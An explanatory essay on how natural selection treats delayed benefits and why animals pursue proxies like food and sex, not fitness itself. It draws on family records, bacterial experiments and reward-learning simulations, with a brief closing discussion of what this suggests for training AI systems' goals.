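Delay weakens selection within a single lifetime too. The biologist Peter Medawar argued in the early 1950s that this is why animals age. Suppose one animal in five dies every year, whatever its age, and the survivors breed at a steady rate. A mutation that kills its carriers at age 10 reduces their expected offspring by 11%, because only 11% live that long. If it kills at 20, the reduction is about 1%. If it kills at 45, the reduction is about 0.004%, which is too little for selection to remove the mutation reliably from an effective population of 10,000. Mutations that do harm late in life can therefore accumulate, and the animals begin to age. George Williams added that an allele that does serious damage in old age can still spread if it helps a little in youth.

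Hamilton generalised the argument in 1966. The strength of selection against a cause of death at a given age depends on how many offspring a newborn can expect to have after that age. Selection stays at full strength until breeding begins, then declines to zero at the end of the reproductive years.

By this formula, selection should do nothing to keep women alive after the menopause, yet many live for decades more. According to the grandmother hypothesis, older women who stayed healthy helped their daughters to raise more children, and so spread alleles for a long life. The anthropologist Rogers points out in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* that a benefit to a woman of 50 cannot give her more children but may give her daughter more. An extra grandchild counts for half as much as an extra child, so the help must be substantial. Kristen Hawkes and other anthropologists developed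 the hypothesis after watching older women of the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, dig up tubers that small children couldn't.

The grandmother hypothesis fits what biologists know about relatedness, but it is difficult to test. Families with long-lived grandmothers may have more surviving children because they are healthier or richer, not because of anything the grandmothers do. The hypothesis also explains long life better than it explains why women stop having children when they do.

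### When relatives stay close together

The halving assumes that people have children with unrelated partners and that the benefits of an act follow the family line. But many acts change a place, and their later effects fall on whoever lives there. If the population mixes completely, those effects fall on carriers and non-carriers alike, so selection does not act on them. Lehmann notes in *The Adaptive Dynamics of Niche Constructing Traits in Spatially Subdivided Populations* that this holds even if the effects eventually drive the population extinct.

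But many animals breed close to where they grew up. Successive generations of beavers can inherit a dam for up to hundreds of years, and if young beavers tend to stay nearby, the later users of a dam are often relatives of its builder. Lehmann (2007), in *The evolution of trans-generational altruism*, models this with patches of *N* adults, from which each young animal leaves with probability *m*. An animal gives up *C* offspring to do something that provides *B*ₜ extra offspring in total to the animals living in its patch *t* generations later. Selection favours the act if

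sum over all *t* of *B*ₜ(1 − *m*)^*t* / *N* > *C*

The factor (1 − *m*)^*t* is the chance that a line of descent from the actor has stayed in the patch for *t* generations. If 10% of the young leave in each generation, this chance is 43% after eight generations, whereas it would be 0.4% if it halved every generation.

The halving disappears because mates come from the same patch. A later resident inherited each gene from either its mother or its father. In an outbred population, only one parent belongs to the actor's family, but if both parents grew up in the patch, the gene came from the patch either way.

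Benefits to later generations can make a large difference to whether an allele spreads. Suppose that ten animals share a nest, 10% of the young leave, and the nest loses 10% of its value in each generation. If the nest fell apart after one generation, an allele for building would spread only if the builder's own generation gained more than ten times what the builder lost by doing the work. If later generations inherit the nest, 1.9 times is enough. By the same reasoning, selection can oppose alleles for stripping a place of its food, because the animals that go hungry later are often relatives. This works only if some animals move between patches. If none did, the builder's relatives would compete only with each other for the same *N* places, and the benefits to later generations would cancel out.

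Migrants often move only to the next patch, and their descendants may move back. *Space-Time Relatedness and Hamilton's Rule for Long-Lasting Behaviors in Viscous Populations* (Lehmann, 2010) models groups of 20 animals arranged in a circle, where two animals leave each group per generation, mostly for nearby groups. An animal's relatedness to the future residents of its own and neighbouring patches stays high for up to hundreds of generations. This is the longest horizon in any of these models, and it depends on the population size and environment never changing. Few real places stay the same for so long, so the horizon in nature is probably much shorter.

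These models also give the rate at which selection discounts future benefits to an animal's group. *Individual and social discounting in a viscous population* (Sozou, 2009) starts from the principle that such benefits matter to the extent that future members of the group are likely to be kin. If migrants choose a new group at random, the discount rate is the probability of dying multiplied by the probability of migrating. *The evolution of social discounting in hierarchically clustered populations* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2011) confirms this result with a different model. If 10% of adults die each year and 10% of the young migrate, a benefit to the group loses 1% of its value for each year of delay. If all the young migrate, the rate rises to 10%, because an animal can expect no other relatives in its group later, so a delayed benefit counts only if the animal is still alive to receive it.

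Lehmann and Rousset find that when migrants prefer nearby groups, the value of a future benefit can fall quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones, a pattern psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. The value still eventually falls to zero, because after enough generations an animal's descendants are spread evenly through the whole population.

The tendency to stay put can evolve. In *The moulding of intra-specific diversity by selection under ecological inheritance*, Prigent and Mullon modelled a population in which the rate of migration and the use of a local food supply evolve together. The population often split into a type that used up its food and moved on and a type that preserved its food and stayed. Selection can therefore give members of the same species different time horizons.

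### Human impatience

Rogers applied the halving between parent and child to how people save. He imagined a mother who can either use something now or save it for her daughter to use at the same age, one generation later. The daughter's relatedness to her is one half, so saving is worthwhile only if the amount at least doubles by then. With a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, doubling requires growth of ln 2 / 28.9, or 2.4% a year. Rogers assumed prehistoric populations hardly grew, and concluded that evolved preferences should lead to long-term interest rates of about 2% a year after inflation. He considered this close to the rates economists observe.

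The derivation doesn't hold, despite the striking match. In a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, the economists Robson and Szentes (2008) point out that a mother can save for her daughter in many ways. A woman with a newborn at 20 can save for when her daughter is 20, and a woman with a newborn at 30 can save for when hers is 30. Saving breaks even at 3.5% a year in the first case and 2.3% in the second, so no single interest rate can satisfy both. Robson and Szentes also object that Rogers's measure values all children of the same age equally, even though a child who receives more from its parents is more likely to survive and leave descendants. In their own example, parents give resources to their young but save nothing for a daughter to use when she reaches her parents' current age, and no particular interest rate follows.

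Robson and Szentes support the general approach, and the relatedness of one half, which comes from having two parents, still matters in their example. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* examines a single-sex model in which transfers between generations lead to an interest rate equal to the population growth rate. That rate would have been close to zero for most of prehistory.

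The models also differ on the age at which people should be most patient, which makes them a poor basis for predicting an interest rate. Rogers predicted that young adults would discount delays of five to ten years more steeply than children or older adults do. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, likewise find that younger people may be "too impatient" and older people "too patient". Kageyama (2011), in *The intertemporal allocation of consumption, time preference, and life-history strategies*, finds nearly the opposite, with discounting lowest in early adulthood.

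## What do family records and laboratory evolution show about long-run selection?

Traits that raise the number of children may usually also raise the number of descendants several centuries later, though they need not. If so, selection that acts on only the next few generations will still favour most traits that lead to many distant descendants. Some European church records go back far enough to check this.

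### Ten generations in two Swiss parishes

Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023), in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, used the records of Linthal and Elm, two farming parishes in the Swiss canton of Glarus, to build a family tree of almost 45,000 people born between 1562 and 1996. They wanted to know how much each person born between 1575 and 1734 had contributed to their parish's gene pool in 1990, about ten generations later.

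Nobody has DNA from the early villagers, so the researchers calculated each villager's expected share of the parish's gene pool in 1990. They added up the villager's relatedness to all of their descendants living there that year, then divided by the parish's population.

For 73% of the early villagers the share was zero. About 53% never had a grandchild, and another 20% had grandchildren but no descendants in the parish by 1990. Those whose lines lasted contributed 0.1% each on average, and the most successful man contributed 0.6%. For the 2,230 people with complete records, the researchers then tested how well simple facts about a person's life predicted these shares:

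| What is known about the person | Variation in genetic contribution explained |
|---|---|
| Length of life | 13% |
| Number of children born | 28% |
| Number of children who reached adulthood | 32% |
| Number of grandchildren | 57% |

Many children in these parishes died young, but the number who survived was not clearly a better guide than the number born. The difference between 28% and 32% was too small to distinguish from chance. Erik Postma, one of the researchers, told the Swiss research magazine Horizons (2023) that parents who lost a child often had another to make up for it.

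Young and colleagues also checked whether children from larger families did worse, as they would if their parents had spread food and care too thinly. These children contributed slightly more each. This counts against a strong trade-off between the number of children and their prospects, but it doesn't rule one out. Richer parents could have had more children and also given each a better start, which would hide the trade-off.

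Migration weakens all of these predictions. Roughly a fifth of the people in the records left to marry elsewhere, and a villager whose grandchildren all moved to Zurich counts as having no descendants. The number of children would probably have been a stronger predictor if the researchers could have followed the people who left.

### Why an ancestor's contribution settles

In the Swiss data, an individual's genetic contribution had stopped changing much after about eight generations. This matters because a contribution measured in 1990 would be of little interest if it were going to be quite different by 2090. Biologists call the settled value the individual's reproductive value. *The relation between reproductive value and genetic contribution* (Barton and Etheridge, 2011) defines it as the expected number of copies of each of the individual's genes that reach distant generations, given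 the family tree that actually followed. In the paper's simplest model, the contribution settles within about ten generations, whatever the population size.

It settles because luck averages out as descendants multiply. If a woman has two children and one dies young, she loses half her line. If she has 500 descendants in some later generation, a few early deaths among them hardly matter. In a large population of constant size where family size is a matter of chance, each generation has twice as many of her descendants as the last, but each of them counts for half as much. The variation that a generation's luck adds is then half of what the previous generation's luck added:

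total variation = ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1

The number of children therefore explains 50% of the variation in long-run contribution, the number of grandchildren 75%, and the number of descendants in the tenth generation 99.9%. The Swiss figures of 28% and 57% are lower, as expected with so much migration, but they follow the same pattern. The number of grandchildren is a better predictor mainly because it already reflects one more generation of luck.

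Studies of wild birds have found similar results. Reid, Nietlisbach and colleagues (2019), in *Individuals’ expected genetic contributions to future generations, reproductive value, and short‐term metrics*, followed song sparrows on a small Canadian island for 20 years (about eight generations). Lifespan, number of offspring and similar measures each typically explained less than half of the variation in the birds' long-run genetic contributions. Young and colleagues cite an island population of house sparrows in which the number of offspring explained at most 4% of the variation, possibly because the population crashed in the meantime.

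Derrida, Manrubia and Zanette, in *On the genealogy of a population of biparental individuals*, showed that in a closed population of constant size with random mating, about 20% of people eventually have no living descendants and the other 80% become ancestors of everyone. But an ancestor of everyone may still have left no surviving copy of a particular allele, because a parent passes on only half of their alleles to each child. Barton and Etheridge's main result is that an allele's chance of surviving is proportional to the reproductive value of the individual who carried it.

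Differences in how many descendants families leave can keep growing for longer if families pass on something besides genes. Spotted hyenas inherit their social rank from their mothers, and high rank brings food and safer dens. *The legacy of privilege* (Mosna, Courtiol and colleagues, 2026) covers eight generations of hyenas in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater. The most successful 19% of females produced half of all offspring, but only 6% of females accounted for half of all great-grandoffspring. Among males, who usually lose their mother's rank when they join another clan, the figure fell less, from 20% to 9%. Because a daughter takes her mother's rank whichever of her mother's alleles she inherits, a dominant family can spread for generations without selection favouring any allele for its effects.

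### Do the same alleles affect children and grandchildren?

Most of the differences between the Swiss villagers' contributions came from luck, migration and circumstances, which selection cannot act on. The effect of selection depends on whether alleles that lead people to have more children also lead them to have more grandchildren. Geneticists measure this with a genetic correlation, which is one if the genetic differences behind the two numbers are the same and zero if they are unrelated.

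Bolund and Lummaa (2016), in *The effects of resource availability and the demographic transition*, estimated how much genes influence reproduction, using records from eight Finnish parishes between 1705 and 2011. Their method compares relatives of every degree. If genes matter, the number of children someone has should predict a sibling's number of grandchildren better than a cousin's. The final analysis used a family tree of 8,342 people.

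| Group | Genetic correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Born before 1880 | 0.92 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Born after 1880 | 0.88 | 0.74–0.94 |
| Landowners before 1880 | 0.92 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Landless people before 1880 | 0.79 | 0.36–0.93 |

The lowest figure is for landless people, who suffered most in Finland's famines. One would expect an extra child to harm its siblings most in this group, but the interval is so wide that the difference may be due to chance. An additional child was still associated with 2.1 additional grandchildren among the landless, compared with 3.2 among landowners.

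Zietsch, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2014) found an even higher figure in Swedish twins. Their paper, *Perfect genetic correlation between number of offspring and grandoffspring*, reports a genetic correlation that they could not distinguish from one. They compared the number of children one twin had with the number of grandchildren the other had (Medical Xpress, 2014). The match was closer for identical twins, who share all their alleles, than for non-identical twins, who share about half of those that vary.

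Bolund and Lummaa have doubts about the twin method. It assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of other twins, and it leaves out people without siblings, who come from the least fertile families. The tendency to have non-identical twins also runs in families, and may be associated with high fertility. Their own method has a related weakness, because close relatives share homes and incomes as well as genes. They think the true correlation is probably lower than either study suggests.

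Even so, a correlation of 0.9 would mean that about 81% (0.9 squared) of the genetic variation in the number of grandchildren goes along with genetic variation in the number of children. The correlation would be low, or even negative, if much of the genetic variation in family size came from alleles that increased the number of children but reduced the number of grandchildren. For example, if most people have four children, who each have four more, they have 16 grandchildren. Carriers of some allele might have five children but feed them less well, so that each has only three, which makes 15 grandchildren. Evidently, alleles like this did not account for much of the genetic variation in family size in these Finnish and Swedish populations.

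Selection for the number of children alone would already favour much of what increases the number of grandchildren. The fact that a trait benefited its carriers' distant descendants is therefore poor evidence that selection favoured it for that reason. But part of the correlation between the two numbers is inevitable, because nobody can have grandchildren without having children. Neither study follows the genetic correlation beyond grandchildren, and whether small modern families lead to more descendants in later generations is a separate question.

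### Hedging against bad years

Short-term and long-term reproductive success sometimes conflict, and selection can then favour the type that does worse at first. The best-known example is bet-hedging, in which organisms have fewer offspring on average in exchange for less variation from year to year. Many desert plants live for a single season, and some of their seeds stay in the soil for a year or more even when it rains. Those seeds miss the chance to grow and reproduce in a wet year.

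Take an invented desert where wet and dry years are equally common. One type of plant has seeds that all sprout at once. In the other type, half of the seeds sprout and half wait safely in the soil. The table gives the number of seeds next year for each seed this year:

| | Wet year | Dry year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seeds sprout | 3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Half sprout, half wait | 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.10 |

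Sprouting at once gives the higher arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. But growth multiplies from one year to the next. A wet year and a dry year together multiply the sprouters by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the hedgers by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The square root of each product is the geometric mean, which gives the growth per year. After five wet years and five dry ones, in any order, 1,000 sprouter seeds fall to about 78, while 1,000 hedger seeds grow to nearly 2,500.

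Hedging works only if the weather affects all the plants together. If each plant risked drying out independently, good and bad luck would average out within each year. A large population of sprouters would then grow by its arithmetic mean of 1.6 and beat the hedgers.

Selection can favour waiting without any foresight of droughts. Each wet year multiplies the ratio of sprouters to hedgers by 1.5, and each dry year divides it by three. Hedgers therefore become more common in the long run if more than about 27% of years are dry, provided they last until the dry years come. If the two types start out equally common, ten consecutive wet years leave the hedgers with less than 2% of the seeds, and in a small population drift could easily remove them before the next drought.

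### Bacteria that won from behind

A lineage can also overtake its rivals because it has more room to improve. Evolvability is the capacity to produce useful new heritable variation. It does not immediately affect how many offspring an organism leaves, so it is hard to see how selection could favour it.

Richard Lenski's laboratory in Michigan has grown the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* for tens of thousands of generations, freezing samples along the way. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived and tested four strains from generation 500 of one population. Two carried mutations that the researchers already knew would later take over, and the other two belonged to lineages that would die out.

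The eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If the gap had stayed the same, the winners would have disappeared within about another 350 generations. They may have been saved by a lucky mutation, so the researchers reran this stretch of evolution. They started ten new populations from each of the four strains and let each evolve separately for 883 generations. By the end, descendants of the winners were 2.1% fitter on average than descendants of the losers, although they did not win every pairing.

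Part of the explanation is a gene called *topA*, which affects how tightly the cell's DNA coils. Both groups had useful mutations at neighbouring positions in this gene, but the losers' version seems to have removed the benefit of later mutations in another gene, *spoT*. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in six of the 20 populations descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers. When the researchers inserted a *spoT* mutation, it helped a winning strain a great deal but made no significant difference to a losing one.

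Selection worked against the eventual winners for hundreds of generations, rather than favouring them in advance for their potential. They survived because the eventual losers' lead was too small to eliminate them before better mutations arose. If the winners had been three times as far behind, there would have been only about a third as much time for those mutations to arise.

### Selecting whole lineages on purpose

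The *E. coli* result concerned a single episode in one population. Wagner (2022) wrote that biologists still had little experimental evidence that selection had shaped evolvability. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) then reported a three-year experiment in which the survival of lineages depended on their evolvability.

The researchers used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can make cellulose to form a mat on the surface of its broth. Each lineage had to switch repeatedly, by mutation, between a form that makes the mat and one that doesn't, with six days to lose the mat and three to regain it. A single cell of the required form then founded the next round. If a lineage had produced no such cell by the deadline, the researchers declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. They ran four populations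 of eight lineages each.

One population died out at the 48th switch. In two others, lineages with a broken DNA-repair gene took over, and their mutation rates were 300 and 350 times the original. These cells switched more reliably but also picked up mutations all over the genome. In the remaining population, the mutation rate rose about 10,000-fold at one place in one gene and stayed normal elsewhere.

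The change depended on a stretch of seven DNA letters near the start of the gene. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the seven shifts how they read everything after it. This turns off the gene and starts cellulose production. Losing the extra copy reverses the change. Repeated stretches also cause copying errors, so each additional repeat makes the next switch more likely. Once lineages began to switch this way, the share that went extinct in each round fell from 26% to 10%.

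Barnett and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment in which immediate success could conflict with later success. They started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy, cut the population size to a thirtieth and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages met the first deadline by losing the extra copy, and all of these went extinct in the next round. The lineages that lasted had met the first deadline by adding three more copies. After ten rounds, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

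The evolved gene reflects a long history of the same two conditions alternating, not foresight of the next change, and it might be useless against a new kind of challenge. The mutations that led to it spread within each flask because they produced the form that was growing best there at the time, not because of their later value. Selection for switching ability came from the replacement of failed lineages, and without it all four populations would have died out early. Barnett and colleagues call their set-up contrived, but they think bacteria that have to keep evading an immune system face something similar. Many disease-causing bacteria do have repeats of this kind in the genes that affect how they interact with their hosts.

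### Keeping lineages apart for long enough

Selection can favour delayed success only if lineages keep the trait that distinguishes them and go on competing until its advantage appears. The desert plants need a drought before the sprouters take over, and the *E. coli* winners needed new mutations within about 350 generations. Barnett and colleagues imposed this condition by eliminating every lineage that failed and letting the others multiply.

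Reproduction without sex makes this much easier, because an allele that leaves room for improvement stays together with the improvements that follow. In humans, sex breaks up such combinations, and families soon merge, so no separate families remain to compete. Bet-hedging can still evolve in a species like ours if bad years return often enough, because the allele affects each new generation of carriers.

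## Why do evolved animals pursue food, sex and status, and not fitness itself?

Animals want food, sex, safety and, in many social species, high rank. These are proxies for fitness, which means that animals pursue them and that they correlated with fitness in the conditions that shaped the species. An allele can change what an animal does only by changing its body or brain. In principle, alleles could give an animal a wish to spread its genes, and the animal would then have to work out how. Selection produces proxies instead, partly because mutations can build them in small steps but could hardly build a wish to spread one's genes that way. An animal with limited knowledge would also often leave fewer offspring if it had such a wish in place of its appetites.

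### The squirrel and the sweet tooth

Squirrels hide nuts while food is plentiful and eat them in winter. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the dangers of AI, explains how this habit could evolve without any squirrel having to know that winter was coming. Many of the squirrels' ancestors starved in winter before they could mate in spring. Those with a slight tendency to hide nuts were a little more likely to survive, so alleles for the tendency spread, and alleles that strengthened it could spread later.

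A squirrel could in theory store nuts because it wanted descendants. It would need to understand winter, food and mating and how each affects the next, and it would have to want descendants strongly enough to gather nuts in autumn. A mutation that supplied only one of these requirements would probably not have helped a squirrel through the winter, so it would not have spread. Squirrels' ancestors also had to survive winters long before they had brains that could form such a plan.

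An instinct can work well enough to spread and still be crude. The same essay reports that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide, apparently mostly because they forget where they put them. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignored visible leaks that people had silenced. A beaver that wanted a watertight dam would have blocked those too.

The human taste for sugar, which in Williams's example led people first to ripe fruit and then to candy, probably evolved in the same way. Our ancestors already had taste buds and a reward system, which makes an animal repeat what felt good. A mutation that strengthened the connection between the two could improve its carrier's diet at once. A desire for nutrition itself would have required genes for a concept of health, for knowing which flavours go with healthy food, and for connecting this knowledge to appetite.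 People now have the concept, and it sometimes changes what they eat, but the older taste still influences them too.

### Adaptation executors

In 1992, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote that organisms are better thought of as "adaptation-executers" than as "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier carriers reproduce. An animal executes its adaptations when it responds to a sweet taste or a rival in the way that served its ancestors, whether or not this helps it now.

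The distinction affects how researchers explain behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides recommended asking which brain mechanism produces a habit, and in what past conditions that mechanism spread. Researchers who assume that people maximise fitness will instead ask how the habit helps people reproduce today, and will find overeating hard to explain.

The clearest evidence comes from animals whose surroundings have changed quickly. In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Females of the species are large, brown and shiny, with small dimples on their wing covers. The bottles were also brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps that caught the light in a similar way. Males stayed on the bottles until somebody removed them. For most of the species' history, a male that approached anything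 large, brown and dimpled would have found a female, because nothing else in the landscape looked like that.

Ecologists call such cases evolutionary traps, a term Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman introduced in 2002. A trap appears when a sudden change, usually caused by people, breaks the connection between a cue and the outcome it used to indicate. Mayflies recognise water by the polarised light it reflects. Dry asphalt also reflects polarised light, sometimes more strongly than a stream does, so mayflies lay eggs on roads, where the eggs die. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a natural beach that is the sea, but near a town it may be a street. Because the artificial cue can be stronger than the natural one, animals sometimes prefer the harmful choice even when the good one is available.

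Evolutionary traps are good evidence that these animals respond to cues and have no separate desire for offspring that would correct their mistakes. They don't show how often proxies fail, because researchers are more likely to report a beetle trying to mate with a bottle than one that finds a female. A trap also may not last, because if some members of a population respond less strongly to the false cue, their alleles can spread, provided the population survives long enough.

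### What a wish for fitness would require

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, took up Tooby and Cosmides's view in a series of essays in 2007. In one of them, *Thou Art Godshatter*, he imagines creatures that want only inclusive fitness. They would not need a separate drive to eat, because they would know that they can't reproduce if they starve. They would not enjoy candy or sex for its own sake, and would give up either one whenever it stopped leading to descendants.

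Yudkowsky thinks creatures that pursue fitness itself are possible, but that humans aren't like this because of how our brains evolved. For millions of years before any animal could plan far ahead, brains learned from rewards. To be useful, a reward had to come soon after the behaviour and go along with reproduction in the long run. An apple tastes good at once, and the fat it adds may help its eater survive the winter and mate in spring. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what already felt rewarding, which required only an addition to the existing brain. Replacing all the old rewards with a single wish for fitness would have meant rebuilding much of the brain at once, which a process of small mutations can't do.

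A desire for fitness itself would also have been hard to act on. Hamilton published the theory of inclusive fitness only in 1964, and biologists did not understand until the last century why, for example, helping someone unrelated can pay. Yudkowsky argues that a person who tried to maximise inclusive fitness without this knowledge would "fall flat". If he is right, selection would have favoured keeping the appetites for food, sex and status even in an animal that could have wanted fitness.

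### Tastes that make up for ignorance

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) made the argument about knowledge precise in *Information, evolution and utility*. They show that an agent that fully understands how the world works leaves the most descendants if descendants are all it values. An agent with imperfect understanding usually does better if it also values things like eating and sex for themselves.

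In their model, an animal comes across some food and either takes it or leaves it. If it takes the food, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, which depends on how dangerous the food is to get. If it goes hungry, it survives to reproduce with probability *q*. The animal has estimates of both. It places a value of 1 on reproducing and may also get a pleasure *y* from eating, so it eats if

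*y* + estimated *p* > estimated *q*

In one example, *p* can be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal judges it perfectly. The true value of *q* is always one third, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. When its estimate for eating exceeds its estimate for going hungry by *t*, eating improves its chances by 1/6 + *t*/2 on average. This is zero when *t* is −1/3, so the animal does best if it eats even when its estimate for eating is the lower one, as long as the gap is less than a third. A pleasure of *y* = 1/3 has exactly this effect.

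| | Chance of surviving to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Random estimate of *q*, no pleasure in eating | 50.0% |
| Random estimate of *q*, pleasure of 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Correct knowledge of *q*, no pleasure in eating | 55.6% |

The pleasure recovers nearly half of what the animal loses through ignorance. In this example the animal is too optimistic about going hungry, because its random estimates average one half. But Samuelson and Swinkels show that a taste can help even without such a bias. Tastes affect behaviour only in close decisions, and an animal whose estimates are right on average can still be wrong in those.

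The strength of a desire therefore need not match the importance of what it is for. An animal that likes sex, and knows what leads to it, needs no extra pleasure in courtship. But an urge should be nearly irresistible when the animal's own judgement about whether to act on it is almost worthless. People can choose not to blink for only a few seconds, for example, and they are unlikely ever to have reliable evidence that they should hold out for longer.

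Better knowledge would make such tastes unnecessary, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust a taste far more easily than it can build in knowledge. If people vary in how much they like carrots, selection favours the strength of liking that works best, even though nobody knows about vitamin A. A brain born understanding vitamin A would need many more changes, all found by trial and error. Individuals couldn't learn this for themselves either, because nobody could test quickly enough which nutrients lead to healthy births. The model is heavily simplified, because its animal interprets all evidence by one fixed rule. Real animals have many rules, but still far fewer than the kinds of situation they meet.

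The same reasoning could explain some inner conflicts. Many people can leave cashews in the pantry but can't resist a bowl of them on the table. A hunter may well be right that a trip is too dangerous this season, but someone who turns down a meal because food seems plentiful may be wrong about next year's famine. An appetite that grows when food is within reach leaves the decision to hunt mostly to judgement and the decision to eat mostly to instinct. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, give a related explanation of why people routinely expect more pleasure from a choice than they get. Someone who foresaw that a promotion would soon feel normal might not work as hard for it, so an exaggerated expectation can be useful.

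### Learners that do better without fitness as their reward

Computer scientists have tested a similar idea in simulations, using reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Engineers normally choose the reward, but *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nature provides no such reward for animals, so their preferences must have come from evolution.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto looked for the rewards that selection would favour. They gave each simulated animal a fitness score, tried thousands of rewards, and recorded which led to the highest scores. In one experiment the animals lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating raised an animal's fitness and drinking did not, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat.

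The researchers tested 3,240 rewards. Many led to higher fitness than the best reward based only on eating, and all of these penalised thirst, even though only eating counted towards fitness. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the animals didn't eat often enough. An animal rewarded only for eating could have learned what water was for if it had unlimited time, but its life was too short.

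Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more extreme case. A simulated bird searches for worms at the ends of three corridors and can't see a worm until it reaches it. Whenever the bird eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps:

| What the bird finds rewarding | Worms eaten |
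|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, and doing things it has not done recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that received no reward. It planned its moves with a model of the world learned from experience, but the model could not represent which corridors the bird had already checked. The bird kept expecting worms where it had found them before, and got stuck. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, which kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor. Without some reward for eating, it would seldom have eaten the worms it found.

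In another of these experiments, boxes held food only in the second half of each animal's life. The best reward made opening a box more attractive than doing nothing, even while the boxes were empty. The animals ran back and forth opening boxes for no immediate benefit, which looks much like the play of young animals. When food appeared, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them.

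A reward for something other than fitness helps only because these learners are limited. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. At intermediate planning depths, a reward for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. At a depth of eight steps, the bird could plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and no reward did better than a reward just for eating.

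In all these experiments, a computer searched through possible rewards without mutation or inheritance, although Sorg mentions another group that used simulated evolution. The experiments therefore show which desires would serve fitness best, but not whether selection would produce them. Even so, they count against the idea that animals' desires differ from fitness only because evolution failed to give them the right goal. For the bird in the corridors, a desire for what counted as fitness was close to the worst it could have had. But the advantage of proxies should shrink as animals get better at planning, and humans plan much further ahead than squirrels.

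### Why don't people simply want grandchildren?

People who write about AI often say that animals don't want fitness because they have no concept of it. One example is *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, an online AI safety post about training language models on people's ratings of their answers. The post argues that early humans knew nothing of genetic fitness, so there was no genetic "knob" by which evolution could have made them value it more. Language models do have some understanding of kindness, and the author hopes that training could strengthen it.

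A commenter objected that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours'. This number is a very good proxy for fitness, so if understanding something were enough for selection to make people want it, people should have an overriding wish for grandchildren. The commenter had no such wish. Two grandchildren sounded nicer than none, but a hundred sounded worse, and a love of reading influenced the commenter's daily life far more.

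The commenter suggested four other obstacles. Working out how a friendship today might affect the number of one's grandchildren takes time and effort that early humans may have needed for other things. They may not have been intelligent enough to plan that far ahead. Selection tends to modify what already exists. And genes affect thoughts so indirectly that perhaps no small mutation would strengthen the desire for fitness itself. The commenter thought that most of these obstacles apply to AI training as well, though a neural network's parameters affect its concepts more directly than genes affect ours.

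The author replied that selection probably did give people some desire for surviving grandchildren, and restated the argument as a list of conditions. Selection can strengthen a goal only if people sometimes have it and make plans for it, they carry out the plans, the plans work, and genes can increase the whole tendency. A wish for genetic fitness fails the first condition, while a wish for grandchildren may have met it and failed a later one. The author conceded that the example of grandchildren fits this argument but may fit rival explanations just as well.

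The commenter is right that a missing concept can't be the whole explanation. But there is good reason to doubt the commenter's other claim, that a person who cared only about the number of their grandchildren would probably have had higher fitness even in ancestral conditions. Grandchildren are born decades after many of the decisions that affect their number. Samuelson and Swinkels also cite an argument by the economist Arthur Robson that an agent which values only descendants has too small a sample to learn what works. A woman who loses two of her six children can't tell which of her choices mattered. Hunger and affection for a crying baby give much faster guidance.

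A strong wish for grandchildren, added to the usual drives, would have avoided this problem, but it might have added little, because it could have increased fitness only where the other drives led people to the wrong decision. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and loved the babies that followed were already doing most of what leads to grandchildren. The Finnish and Swedish family records are consistent with this, since the alleles that led people to have more children were largely the ones that led to more grandchildren. There must have been exceptions, such as decisions about how far apart to space births or whom a daughter should marry, and parents in many societies did plan marriages and inheritances with heirs in mind. A modest wish for grandchildren may have been enough for those decisions. Reliable contraception has since made the wish for children matter much more, because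 sex no longer has to lead to them.

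## Do modern people still act in ways that spread their genes?

Most people today could raise more children than their great-great-grandparents did, because food is more plentiful and few babies die, but they have fewer. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. According to a 2025 summary by Università Cattolica, the figure was about five in the 1960s, and the UN expects it to reach 1.8 by 2100.

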